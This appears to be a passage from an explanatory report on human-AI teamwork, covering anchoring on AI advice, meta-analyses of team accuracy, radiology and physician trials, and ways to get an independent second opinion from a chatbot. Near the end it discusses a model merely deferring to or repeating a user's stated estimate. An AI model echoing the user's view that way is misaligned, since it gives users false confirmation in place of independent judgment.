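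Rosbach and colleagues call the weight on the AI an anchoring effect, but nearly equal weights are sensible when the AI is about as accurate as the expert. Experts' estimates also vary from one day to the next, and a group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many correct estimates turn wrong from this variation alone.

Time pressure also affects when people should consult a language model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote better essays if they worked alone before getting access to the model, while people under time pressure did better with access from the start. Requiring everyone to form their own view first could therefore hurt people who don't have time to form a good one.

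AI advice may also stop people from noticing that they don't have a view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants couldn't avoid the advice when it was given. They declined to answer about 35% of the time without advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for correct answers raised the 1% to 7% and made them more willing to overrule bad advice. When someone would otherwise have said "I don't know", the AI's answer is the only opinion, so their agreement with it adds no independent evidence.

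Following an AI can help people who are already anchored on a worse number. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, asked participants how many babies are born in the US each day, after mentioning either 100 or 50,000. They knew that the number was random. The higher number raised the median answer by 24,000 among people without AI, but by only 2,000 among those who had to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. However, 30% of the AI group dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed.

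People can also give an AI too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed most of them. Its help did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they underweighted its predictions.

### Whether teams beat their better member

Experiments mostly find that teams of a person and an AI do not outperform both members working alone, although in theory even a plain average of their estimates can. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever member did better alone.

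Their update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. Teams did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20. Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because researchers identify the better of the two after seeing the scores, which favours whichever was lucky.

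In the permit example, the model was typically off by 10 days and the user by 20. Averaging their blind estimates gave an error of 11.2 days, while giving the user's estimate its best weight of 0.2 gave 8.9. If the model replies with that better estimate and the user adopts it, the team is more accurate than either member alone. But if the user averages the reply with their own estimate, the error rises to 12.6 days, which is worse than the model alone but still better than the user alone.

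In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision, and the results depended heavily on who was more accurate. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One experiment that used the same design for several tasks illustrates this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
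| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task, where people's decisions about when to trust the AI made the result worse.

Giving the AI the final say can reverse this. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, had 11 radiologists and an image-reading model predict whether a tumour would show up on a scan with contrast dye. They used only scans taken without the dye. The figures are the average of the accuracy on tumours that showed up and those that didn't:

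| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist who saw the model's prediction | 74.3% |
| Model alone | 82.4% |
| Model that received the radiologist's prediction and confidence | 84.1% |

The model's gain from the radiologists was within the margin of error. But the result in the last row was almost 10 points better than the result in the second, although both combined a radiologist with the same model.

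Agreement between radiologists also rose when they saw the model's predictions, from 0.33 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this increase must reflect better accuracy, but the radiologists had also received advice from the same model. A hospital that asks a second radiologist to check the first would get a less independent check if both had consulted the model.

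The average pattern has exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with advice from a language model did about 10% better than the person or the model working separately, whichever was better. All three arrangements also used a conventional ordering algorithm. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of clinicians and language models did not consistently outperform the AI alone, and that the evidence was still very uncertain.

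### Keeping both opinions independent

Neither order in the physicians' trial kept both opinions independent, because physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's answer before giving their own, and in the AI-second group the model was given the physician's answer. Both opinions are independent only if the physician writes down an answer before seeing the model's and the model receives only the case. Some physicians in the AI-second group did this when they pasted in the case and forgot to include their answers. The researchers treated this as a failure to follow instructions, but it would have been a better protocol for getting a second opinion.

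Anyone can do the same with an ordinary chatbot by writing down their estimate, then asking the question in a new conversation without mentioning the estimate. The wording also has to be neutral, because "Is 90 days enough?" gives the estimate away. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the user may need to switch that feature off. Withholding the estimate is safer than asking the model to ignore a number it has already read, which didn't work reliably in either the simulated cases or the physicians' trial.

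Writing down an estimate first needn't take long. The radiologists who gave provisional answers spent no more time per X-ray than those who didn't. In the physicians' trial, using the AI second took about a minute longer per case than using it first. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

Even when two opinions are independent, a user who combines them may stick to their own, as the radiologists did for 95% of their disputed answers. Combining the blind estimates with a formula, such as a plain average, avoids this because the weight on the user's estimate doesn't depend on how attached they are to it.

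Formulas can also combine diagnoses. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 cases by physicians and five language models. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than physicians or AI systems alone, because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. A model that copies a physician's list of diagnoses will repeat some of the physician's mistakes, which removes part of that benefit.

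However, a formula doesn't account for the reasons behind an estimate. Suppose the user estimates 80 days and the model 60, and the user has just heard that half the permit office is on leave. The average of 70 is then probably too low. The user and the model should discuss the case, but only after both have seen the two blind estimates. The model can then revise its estimate because of the staff shortage rather than the user's number. If the blind estimates stay on record, the user can also check whether the model changed its estimate after hearing a reason or just deferred to the user. The comparison table in the physicians' trial would have served this purpose if the model had made its list without seeing the physician's.

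Rajpurkar has proposed dividing the work instead. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The drawback is that many cases would get only one opinion, and no clinician would review the cases where the AI was confident but wrong.

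No study has compared these designs directly. Researchers could give everyone the same cases and the same model, and randomly assign them to share their estimate at the start, use a fresh conversation, or accept a formula's average. They would need to score the model's blind answers as well as the final decisions. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a workflow preserves a good second opinion or simply makes people follow a better model.

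### Evidence from everyday use

Very little evidence comes from systems in everyday use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term performance on a task and few looked at what happened to patients. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* mentions a randomised study in which people working with AI screened patients for cancer trials as accurately as people who read the charts manually, and in much less time. That result doesn't show whether the AI's judgments were independent of what the staff already thought.

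Chat logs can't show how often users get an independent second opinion, because they contain only the answer the model gave after reading the user's estimate. With users' permission, a company could rerun a sample of real conversations with the estimate deleted and compare the two answers to see how often the model had been repeating the user's opinion. For questions whose answers are later known, such as how long a permit took, the company could also check which answer was closer.
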